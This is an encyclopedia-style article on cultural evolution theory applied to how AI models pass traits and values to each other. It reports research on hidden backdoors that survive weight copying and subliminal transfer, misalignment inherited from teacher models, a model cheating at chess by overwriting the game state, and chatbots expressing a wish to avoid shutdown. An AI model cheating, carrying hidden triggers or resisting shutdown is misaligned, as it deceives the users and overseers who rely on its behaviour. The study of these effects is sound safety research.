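# Cultural evolution theory applied to how AI systems pass on values

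## The theory of cultural evolution and the ways AI systems pass things on

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as words, recipes, beliefs, tools, manners and moral rules. Researchers study this change much as biologists study change in species, examining which items vary within a population, how they pass from one person to the next, and why some become common while others die out. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the theory to artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from text written by people and, increasingly, by other models. Many also read each other's messages while they work. A habit that appears in one system can therefore turn up in another, and the pressing question for AI safety is whether values can spread the same way.

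### Culture, traits and how they change

Following the ecologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, the field usually defines culture as "information capable of affecting individuals' behavior" that people acquire from other members of their species by teaching, imitation and other kinds of social transmission (quoted in Mesoudi 2017, *Pursuing Darwin’s curious parallel*). A woman's command of the Cornish language counts as culture on this definition, but her eye colour does not.

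Knowing how to make a Cornish pasty is a cultural trait, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). That knowledge belongs to a person, and cultural evolutionists mostly treat a group's culture, such as "Cornish culture", as a tally of what its members individually know and do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) lists desires and values among cultural traits, alongside skills and artefacts, so the theory already covers values. Counting them is harder. The anthropologist Adam Kuper complained that an idea about God cannot be separated from the other ideas that surround it in a religion, and a value such as loyalty may be just as difficult to isolate and count.

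Variation means that different traits exist in the same population. Some Americans, for example, say "sneaked" and others say "snuck". Transmission means that a trait passes from one individual to another through social learning, as when an Aka child in the Central African Republic learns to forage from a parent. Barry Hewlett and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza studied the Aka in 1986, in one of the first attempts to measure who teaches whom. They estimated that learning from parents was extremely important there, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024).

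Selection is change that happens because people adopt some traits more readily than others. Drift is change that comes from chance in who copies whom. They are easy to confuse because a trait can become common by luck. Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, tried to tell them apart in 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, using some 700,000 occurrences in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They compared each verb's history with a model in which every learner picks at random among the forms they encounter. Even that model can produce the smooth S-shaped rise that linguists had often read as a sign of selection. They could reject pure chance for six verbs, and in four of these, including "snuck" for "sneaked" and "dove" for "dived", speakers had favoured the irregular form. They could not rule out drift for "spilled" over "spilt" or "burned"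 over "burnt". With 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent cases of selection, so one or two of the six may be flukes, though the overall pattern of results makes it very unlikely that all of them are. Likewise, the spread of a phrase or preference among AI agents is not by itself evidence of selection.

### Where the theory came from and what it explains

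Charles Darwin remarked in 1871 that languages and species develop in "curiously parallel" ways. Writers of the late 1800s used the idea to rank societies from savagery to civilisation, and racial theorists used it too. By the early 20th century, most social scientists avoided evolutionary ideas.

Cultural evolution theory came back through population genetics. In the late 1960s the physicist William Shockley and the psychologist Arthur Jensen were arguing in public that genes explained racial differences in intelligence. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (Brinitzer, 2024) traces the field's beginnings to geneticists' attempts to answer them. Marcus Feldman, one of the founders, gives much the same account in a work he co-wrote with Fogarty and colleagues. He and Cavalli-Sforza, both at Stanford, wanted models that could separate what parents pass on through genes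 from what they pass on by teaching. They published their first two models in 1973 and a full mathematical treatment, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, in 1981. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* followed in 1985. It added more psychology, including learners who improve a trait before passing it on and learners who prefer to copy the majority or people with prestige.

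In all these models, the modeller starts with a rule for how one individual learns, applies it to everyone, and works out what happens to the population over time. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, for instance, asked why Italian women in the nineteenth century went from having around five children each to having far fewer. Suppose half the women want two children and have two, the other half want five and have five, and every daughter copies her mother. In the next generation only 29 per cent of women want two children, and the share keeps falling. Copying mothers therefore cannot by itself produce the decline in family size. If daughters also learn from teachers, neighbours or friends, the decline can happen, because a trait may then spread even though the people who hold it leave fewer descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy singles out this possibility as a radical departure from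 older Darwinian models. The trait in this example is a preference, which is inferred from how many children the women had.

Some critics doubt that such models explain much. Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that the models leave out power and the particular history of each society. Defenders reply by separating weak claims from strong ones. The weakest claim is only that one can study culture by tracking how common its traits are. The strongest is that traits are replicators, which make copies of themselves much as genes do. Most researchers stay near the weak end, where the objection applies least. It is a stronger objection to explanations by selection. If a tool spreads because people see that it is useful, a historian who has explained why they found it useful may have little left to learn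 from a model.

### The machine culture framework

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) applied this vocabulary to AI in *Machine Culture*. They define machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. Their definition of culture differs from Richerson and Boyd's in one small way. It says the learner acquires information "from other individuals" without mentioning species, so a machine can be one of those individuals. They say machines play a part in variation, transmission and selection, and that people in turn select among machines.

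Their main example of machines as a source of variation is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it played a move to which it had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, saw no human games and became superhuman after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Skill then spread from the machines to human players. The quality of professionals' decisions had barely changed between 1950 and 2016, and then it rose abruptly, partly because players copied the machine and partly because they played moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used.

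Chatbots are the main example of machines as transmitters. A student who asks a language model about photosynthesis gets a version of what the model learned from human text, which is not always faithful to the original. Many models associate nurses with women and doctors with men because their training text contained the same association. They also work poorly in languages with little written material, so a speaker who has a model polish her prose may lose some of its local character.

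Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films, posts or people a website shows each user, act as selectors. They don't create new traits, but they affect which ones people encounter and so which ones they copy. On Twitter, now X, the "who to follow" feature most benefited the accounts that were already the most popular.

People select among machines when they choose which model to buy and when developers decide what to train on. They also select through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Values enter the framework most directly here, since developers use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Brinkmann and colleagues cite side effects of the method, such as chatbots that came to express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut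 down. Selection can also happen when users watch and copy each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each pick an AI assistant and give it a general direction, and those who do badly tend to imitate those who do better. The simulated population never settles permanently on one choice but keeps fluctuating around a typical mix.

Machine culture is still an underdeveloped theory. Its creators call their table of likely effects "tentative conjectures", and the framework classifies cases better than it predicts them. Later work has mostly kept the classification. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers variation, transmission and selection in turn, and again treats people's choice among algorithms as a separate selection process. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence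 and the New Science of Culture*, instead describe AI as both a mirror in which researchers can measure a culture and an engine that changes it. In nearly all of the 2023 examples, a human either passes a trait to a machine or receives one from it. Transmission between machines gets much less attention, and tracing it requires knowing where a model stores what it has learned.

### Weights, context, fine-tuning and distillation

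A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm has the model predict or produce text, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and together they determine how the model responds to any input.

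The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, a model acquires general knowledge from an immense number of examples from across the internet. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt it to a task or a way of behaving. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Fine-tuning and distillation overlap in practice, because a developer can fine-tune a student on text from a teacher, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) explains that a fine-tuned model keeps the internal workings of the model it started from, while a distilled student learns the teacher's way of turning inputs into outputs and may produce those outputs by different internal means.

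Context is the text a model can read at a given moment, such as the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, or a document. It changes what the model does without changing the weights, and its influence ends when it is gone. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps, can get around this limit by saving notes to a memory file and reading them again later.

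### Four channels

A trait can therefore get from one AI system to another by four routes.

| Channel | What moves | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The file of numbers itself | A second model, identical at the start |
| Training on another model's outputs | Text that a known teacher produced | The student's weights |
| Shared training text | Web pages, books and other writing by people and models | The weights of every model that trains on them |
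| Text read in context | Messages, memory files, web pages | The reader's context, for as long as the text stays there |

A company copies its model's weights each time it starts another instance, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall them. Whether this is cultural transmission is debatable. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) criticizes earlier simulations in which agents shared internal representations or gradients (the corrections that training makes to weights), because it holds that cultural evolution needs separate individuals who try out behaviour, observe it in others and reproduce it. By that standard, a copied model has not learned from anyone, and the nearest human comparison is genetic inheritance. The other three channels fit the ordinary definition of culture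 much better.

Distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, so it works even when the teacher's weights are secret. It also passes on things the teacher learned, which is why *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classifies this inheritance as Lamarckian rather than Darwinian. That classification bears on a wider dispute about how Darwinian change in AI is. Shared training text usually has no identifiable teacher, and a model trained on much of the internet may have learned a phrase from thousands of pages. These two channels are also becoming harder to tell apart, since models now write a good deal of the text that later models are trained on.

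Experiments with agents mostly use the fourth channel. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world, agents die and others replace them, but the artefacts they write persist, and later agents can read and build on them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in plain language, observe how others fare, and then vote. The program shows the winning norm to every agent in the next round. The proposals supply variation, the vote and the observed results supply selection, and the broadcast preserves the winner. No weights change, so if someone erased the norm from the agents' context, its effect on their behaviour would presumably vanish. The effect would last longer if a developer later used records of the experiment as training data, because the norm would then have moved to another channel.

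### Stated values, dispositions and conventions

A value, for an AI system, is a stable tendency to prefer some outcomes or actions over others. The system's choices are the evidence for it. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. Much of the research doesn't meet it, because experimenters often measure something that resembles a value but is easier to observe.

A stated value is what a system says it cares about, as when it rates its own honesty on a questionnaire. A behavioural disposition is a tendency in how it acts, such as agreeing with a user who is plainly wrong. A disposition counts as a value only if it holds across situations and guides choices between outcomes. A convention is a pattern that each party follows because the others do, like driving on the left. Drivers lose nothing if the whole country switches sides, whereas a person who values honesty would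 mind if everyone around her started lying.

AI agents can pass on conventions without any sign that they also pass on values. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented their own languages, and new agents learned some of them. These learners included agents built on weaker models that could not have constructed such a language alone. This is good evidence of social transmission, but the study did not test the learners' preferences.

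A model's stated values can differ from its dispositions just as easily. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers instructed models to take on an agreeable persona. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable, but their behaviour hardly changed in tests of risk-taking and of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for the conditions under which models' descriptions of themselves do predict their behaviour. They gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then tested those behaviours with four tasks: a card game with risky choices, pressure to go along with others, a check on whether stated confidence held steady, and a measure of unconscious stereotyping. When questionnaire and test took place in the same conversation, the correlation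 between them averaged 0.40 on the first three tasks, about what psychologists find in people. On stereotyping it was −0.59, meaning that the more firmly a model said it would sort words without bias, the more stereotyped its sorting was. Results varied widely between models, from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both of these models are now more than a year old.

The researchers then put the questionnaire and the test in separate conversations, so that a model could no longer see its own answers. The link between questionnaire answers and behaviour broke down for sycophancy, where models followed whatever the prompt suggested and behaved inconsistently across conversations. Stereotyping behaviour, which training had fixed in place, was almost perfectly consistent. The consistency of honesty fell in between, and its link with the questionnaire remained. Personas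 made the models' self-descriptions more consistent across conversations but did not bring their behaviour into line with those descriptions.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that the three kinds of trait tend to spread through different channels. A message or a memory file can probably change what an agent says it values, or teach it a convention, within minutes. A disposition from training should go wherever the weights go, and may persist even when the agent reads a lot of text that contradicts it. An experiment in which agents read a moral principle and then repeat it therefore measures only a stated value. To show that a value had spread, the experimenter would have to remove the principle from the agents' context, start a new conversation and see what the agents choose.

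## Exact copying of weights and inexact copying through text and data

Fidelity is the probability that a trait survives one act of transmission unchanged. It matters because improvements can build on each other only if each one lasts until somebody improves on it. If a sailor invents a better knot and his apprentices forget it, the next inventor starts again from the old one. In 2012 the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland modeled this process mathematically. In their model, small increases in fidelity were enough to make traits accumulate, while the rate at which individuals invented entirely new traits made little difference.

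Small differences in copying fidelity matter because they compound. If a trait survives each step with probability f, it survives n steps with probability fⁿ. At 98 per cent fidelity, the chance of survival falls below one half after 35 steps and is about 0.36 after 50. At 99.9 per cent, it is still about 0.95 after 50 steps and takes 693 to fall to one half. A computer copying a file can compare the copy with the original and try again if a single bit differs, so the chance stays at practically 1 however long the chain.

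This arithmetic applies to a single line of descent. A trait can survive much worse copying if it has a large audience. Suppose each holder teaches two others with 60 per cent fidelity. Each good copy then leaves 1.2 good copies on average, so the trait can spread even though any one line would soon lose it. AI systems often have large audiences, since one model's outputs can train any number of others.

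### Copied weights

A copied weight file has every disposition that training gave the original, including those nobody has tested for, whereas a human apprentice can hardly pick up a habit that her master never shows. In *Beyond Owls*, for example, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of the model Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. On average, the three models answered in French to 95.5 per cent of prompts with female names from their training, and to none of the others. Researchers call a hidden rule of this kind a backdoor. A tester who never typed a woman's name would not notice it, and anyone who copied the file would copy the rule too.

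Exact copies of a model behave alike only while they are given the same text. But even a thousand of them add no variety of dispositions to a population.

Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, but not the training process that produced them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, retrained Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, from the same random starting weights and on the same text in the same order. But they used 8 processors where the original developers had used 32, which changes the order in which the processors add numbers and therefore the rounding errors. These errors can build up over 143,000 training steps, and the retrained models differed from the original much more than one might expect.

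### Values written down as text

A text contains only what someone wrote down, and what it passes on depends on how the reader interprets it. For example, a developer can describe the desired values in an agent's context. The description is copied exactly, but the agent may not act on it.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested this with about 1,200 simulated people based on real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, work, politics and family. They used ten of each respondent's answers to rate that person high, medium or low on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression. Each simulated person received this profile, a short biography and a randomly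 assigned style of arguing.

The agents then discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, in about 4,000 conversations of around 15 turns each. After each conversation, a summary of what happened and how it might have affected the agent's values went into the agent's memory. The researchers could therefore distinguish agents that never expressed their profile from agents that expressed it at first and lost it later. More than half the agents never expressed their profile, and only 2 to 7 per cent drifted afterwards. Most of the loss happened when an agent first had to turn a written profile into behaviour, before other agents could have had much influence on it.

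Removing the biographical details made some models follow the agents' profiles more faithfully. Perhaps these models had been guessing an agent's values from its country or job and relying on the guess more than on the written profile. Agents with a persuasive style were less faithful to their profiles. Across the whole population, moderate profiles tended to collapse towards traditional and survival values, and some combinations that are rare among real people became too common.

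The study measured the values agents expressed in argument and did not test what they would choose when something was at stake. Its measure is also strict. A person's views on religion and security do not determine her views on water limits, so some of the mismatches may not be failures of transmission. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are now old, and the third, Gemma-4-E4B, is small. Newer models may follow a written profile better. Still, if agents take on fewer than half of the written profiles they are given, it matters little how reliably they pass them on afterwards.

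### Subliminal learning

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can also acquire the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026.

They told a teacher model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers, and threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the teacher's original model, on the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about owls. They then asked the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

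When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed all numbers with negative associations.

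Transfer mainly occurred when teacher and student were the same model, and it failed from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. It mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the numbers among the teacher's answers. This suggests that, at least in GPT-4.1 nano, the signal depended more on the order of the numbers than on which numbers appeared.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights, w. In their argument, giving the teacher its preference moves its weights to w + εd, where d is a direction in the space of all possible weights and ε is the small distance moved. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

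If the student is then trained to match these outputs by minimising the squared difference, one small step moves it by δ = ηεJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's direction is δ·d = ηε‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative because it is a square multiplied by positive numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the change in the student's squared distance from the teacher as ‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·d). When the overlap is positive and the step is small enough, this change is negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher.

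The argument applies to any new preference, not just one for owls, and to any data, not just numbers, as long as the preference changes the teacher's outputs on those data.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result, which guarantees only the direction of the student's first small step and not of the many steps that follow. As a teacher moves farther from the starting weights, the signal at first becomes clearer, but beyond some point the student may recover less of it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the overlap persists over many steps in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Even a student that moves closer to the teacher may not acquire a particular trait, because the teacher may differ from the original in many ways.

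The theorem also leaves open what happens when the starting weights differ, because its derivation fails when the millionth weight in one model has a different function from the millionth weight in another. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. On this account, the teacher works like a random network that turns its preference into an arbitrary pattern of numbers, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from that pattern. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and it predicts no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

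### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) raised a different doubt. Most experiments on open models had used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are stored in large tables, and LoRA replaces each table W with W + (α/r)BA. Here B and A are two thin tables, r is their width, or rank, and α scales the addition. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

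Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, strengthened as rank increased, and then weakened again. The untrained Qwen model named cats in 9.5 per cent of its answers, while students of a cat-loving teacher named them in 39 per cent at rank 8 and only about 1 per cent at rank 256. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers either by memorising which digits are common or by taking on the preference behind them, and that it takes on the preference only at some ranks.

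They also found that the preference depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. Qwen models normally run with one that tells the model it is Qwen. Students trained with this prompt on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test included the same prompt, but in 12.9 per cent when the researchers left it out. Switching on the LoRA addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. A preference that depends this much on one prompt is closer to a triggered habit than to a value.

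In a July reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Feng (2026) repeated the experiment on the same Qwen model and found the same rise and fall when every rank used the same learning rate (the size of each training step). Low ranks need larger steps, and they transferred the preference well once each rank had its own best learning rate. High ranks and full fine-tuning still did not transfer it with 10,000 lists. With 250,000 lists, every LoRA rank passed on the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of lists grew towards a million.

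Variety mattered more than repetition, as training twice on 25,800 different lists worked better than training 40 times on the same 10,000. According to Feng, the signal is in a few positions where teachers with different favourites would continue the list differently. Each such position rules out some possible favourites, so the student needs many of them. The preference also extended beyond direct questions about favourites, as the students mentioned the animal when asked for any short story.

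Tang and colleagues (October 2026) also tested full fine-tuning, using Pythia-160M and two teachers, one that preferred dogs and one that preferred lions. Each teacher taught copies of the model it came from. The researchers found no transfer at any of eight learning rates with AdamW, the usual training algorithm, which adapts the step size for each weight. The preferences did transfer with plain gradient descent, though more weakly than through LoRA, and the students became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

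"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word. The three studies do agree that full fine-tuning with the usual algorithm passes on little or nothing from 10,000 lists. This is only partly reassuring, because developers often train on far more data, though seldom on a million examples as uniform as these. Neither reply overturned the finding about system prompts. Feng varied the ranks, learning rates and data, and Tang and colleagues used models that have no system prompt.

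In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps and then began to do so quite suddenly, even though the probability it gave to the word "cat" had been rising smoothly all along. The usual way of generating answers ignores unlikely words, so a tester who only reads answers can miss an inherited preference that is already forming.

### Transfer between different models

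Tang and colleagues' main experiments tested what a teacher and student must have in common. They used LoRA on families of small models in which they could vary the starting weights, the training text and its order, the size and the architecture. These were base models, which continue text but do not chat, so the researchers measured the probability each gave to the animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". They counted a student as a clear case if its probability was higher than that of every control student, each of which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

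| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order of text | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |
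| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

So a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues counted 774 clear cases of transfer across architectures, where chance would rarely have produced more than 229. But the effect is far smaller without one. The median gain between Pythia and OLMo was 2.5 points, counting only the 14 per cent of students that beat every control. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came only after long training that also damaged the students' command of language. These students all trained with LoRA, so the experiments are not evidence of transfer between different models under full fine-tuning.

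The effect of sharing starting weights also varied between model families. Among Pythia models that differed in only one respect, 47 per cent of cases were clear when the models had the same starting weights, and 16 per cent when they had the same order of text. Among OLMo models, which have about a billion weights, 37 per cent were clear with the same starting weights and different text, and 48 per cent with different starting weights and the same text, a result the theorem gives no reason to expect.

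Part of the explanation may be what carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with artificial ones that kept each number as common as it had been at the start of the teacher's lists but put the numbers in random order. These lists preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. This differs from what Cloud and colleagues found when they shuffled numbers in GPT-4.1 nano. A student with a different internal structure might learn more easily from how common certain numbers are than from subtle patterns in their order, though this is a guess.

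A second set of experiments gave much more consistent results between different models. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied the probability it would have given to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some with models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Much of this was not very subliminal, because although the researchers had excluded text that mentioned bears, the student could still learn the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear" at each point. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M when the researchers removed animal names from the training signal.

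Teaching and learning also turned out to be separate abilities. Tang and colleagues took saved versions of Pythia from different stages of its training and had each teach the others. One version from partway through was a better teacher than student. In the experiments with bears, Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. The fidelity of subliminal learning therefore depends on which model is teaching which, so calculations about long chains of copying can't use a single figure for it.

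### Related traits, skills and misalignment

Nearly all of these experiments are about favourite animals, with a few on trees, colours and bands. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked whether the student acquires the teacher's exact favourite or something close to it. They gave teachers preferences for particular cities, animals and colours (30 of each), and measured how much training on the teacher's outputs raised the student's probability of naming each item in the category. They tested five models of about 7 to 8 billion weights, always using the same model as teacher and student.

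In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 per cent), some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The gains were usually among similar items. In 508 cases, an item from the same group, such as another shade of the same colour or another city in the same region, gained more than the favourite. These gains are measured against the untrained model, so an unlikely answer can gain a lot and remain unlikely, but the pattern held when the researchers ranked the final probabilities instead.

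Subliminal learning has low fidelity even where it works, if fidelity means that a trait arrives unchanged. It often passes on the general area of a preference but loses the detail, much as people retelling a story may replace an odd detail with a familiar one. A developer who tests a student model only for the teacher's exact trait could conclude that nothing had been passed on.

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits more complicated than favourites, including the backdoor that switches to French. They trained students on number lists from teachers with this backdoor. The students answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and to none of the others. The backdoor passed through lists that contained neither names nor French, though far less reliably than in a copied file, where it would still work 95.5 per cent of the time. Students also picked up a skill. Training on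 answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that counted letters with 95.2 per cent accuracy raised a student's accuracy at counting from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. Training on the same answers did not improve Nemotron, a model from another family.

Their experiment on cheating comes closer to a value, because it measured what the student did. In a chess game against a strong program, the model could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers pushed a teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, into cheating by adding a fixed signal to its internal activity, and it then tried to cheat in nearly every game. Students built from the same model trained only on the teacher's number lists, and they tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games. The rate was 10.9 per cent for the untrained model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers that had not been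 pushed towards cheating. With three students and 64 games for each, the exact rate is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Besides the lists, though, these students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each point. For the backdoor, the researchers also tried plain lists without the probabilities. They needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student came to follow the rule on 17 per cent of prompts with female names before falling back to 8.5 per cent. Text collected from the internet doesn't include such probabilities, so traits this complex should pass less easily to models trained on it.

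Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, directly measured misalignment in student models trained on a teacher model's answers. They fine-tuned teachers to give one kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and then had them answer harmless questions on 29 topics. Gemini-2.5-Flash removed any answers that still looked misaligned, and the students trained on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of test questions, the teachers to 83.3 per cent, and the students to 57.6 per cent. Some of the students' misalignment may have come from slanted advice that the filter missed. When the teachers instead solved mathematics problems, which leave little room for a slant, the students' rate was 25.6 per cent, even with more than six times as many examples.

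These figures give a rough measure of fidelity. Students of the first kind kept about two thirds of the misalignment their teachers had gained, and those that learned from mathematics kept about a quarter. If each generation of students taught the next and the same shares applied every time, about an eighth of the misalignment would remain after five generations in the first case and a thousandth in the second, whereas copied weights would lose nothing. In practice the shares would probably change, since developers mix in other text and may notice and remove a harmful trait.

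Good behavior passed from teacher to student more completely than bad behavior did. Askin and colleagues took students that already gave harmful answers and trained them with well-behaved teachers on the same general questions. The students' rate of misaligned answers fell almost to that of the original model, whereas students trained by bad teachers had never become quite as bad as their teachers. The researchers suspect that the models' earlier safety training explains the difference, because a good teacher only had to restore the behavior that training had instilled.

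## What counts as a population when agents share weights

Models of cultural evolution usually start from a number, N, of individuals who can learn from one another. Tasmania shows why N might matter. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes the tools they then lost. Seven thousand years ago, a site called Rocky Cape had one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later it had one for every fifteen, and bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that too few people were left in Tasmania to maintain complex skills.

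When a company runs a thousand agents on one model, the agents share their weights, and therefore most of their habits and blind spots. Population models assume individuals who differ from each other and make their own mistakes, so anyone who applies them to AI has to decide what to count as an individual.

### Instances, versions and memories

When a thousand running agents share the same weights, the population is a thousand if we count instances and one if we count model versions, meaning distinct sets of weights. A compromise is to treat two agents as different individuals if either their weights or their memories differ.

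Suppose two copies of a model have worked for different firms. One has notes with instructions to ask before deleting files, and the other has notes with instructions to delete them without asking. Counting versions gives one, which misses this difference even though later sessions at each firm will read that firm's notes and behave the same way. Counting instances gives two, which is right here but would be wrong if the notes were identical and the agents interchangeable. Counting each distinct combination of model and memory gives two in the first case and one in the second.

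When a firm switches its assistant to a new model and keeps the old notes, the two models share a memory file. The old and new assistants are more like two people who have read the same diary than a single agent, because notes alone don't determine how a model will behave. The simulated people of Atif and colleagues, for example, often failed to act on their written profiles.

Botanists have a similar problem with aspens, because thousands of trunks can grow from a single root system and share its genes. A forester estimating timber counts trunks, while a geneticist studying variety counts root systems. The right count for AI also depends on the trait. If training made a model flatter its users, a thousand copies of it count as one case of flattery, because they all got the habit from the same training. A habit that comes from memory files can have as many variants as there are different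 files.

### Selection between versions and within them

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes this more precise. Henrich uses its simplest form, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any measurable trait, such as how often an agent admits its mistakes, and z̄ is its average. An agent's w is its number of successors divided by the average number. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors, so it measures selection. E(wΔz) is the average difference between agents and their successors, whether from copying errors or deliberate changes.

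If the agents run several model versions, the selection part splits again:

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_g(w, z)] + E(wΔz)

W and Z are the averages of w and z within each version. Cov(W, Z) is the covariance of these averages across versions, counting each version in proportion to its number of agents. It is positive if, say, customers abandon the less honest version. Cov_g(w, z) is the covariance of w and z among agents that all run version g, and the equation averages it over versions.

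As a simplification, let an agent's trait be z = θ + c, where θ comes from the weights and c from the context. Within a version g, θ is the same for every agent, so it doesn't covary with fitness w, and Cov_g(w, z) = Cov_g(w, c). Selection among copies can therefore act only on differences in context. If the contexts are also identical, there are no lasting differences for selection to act on.

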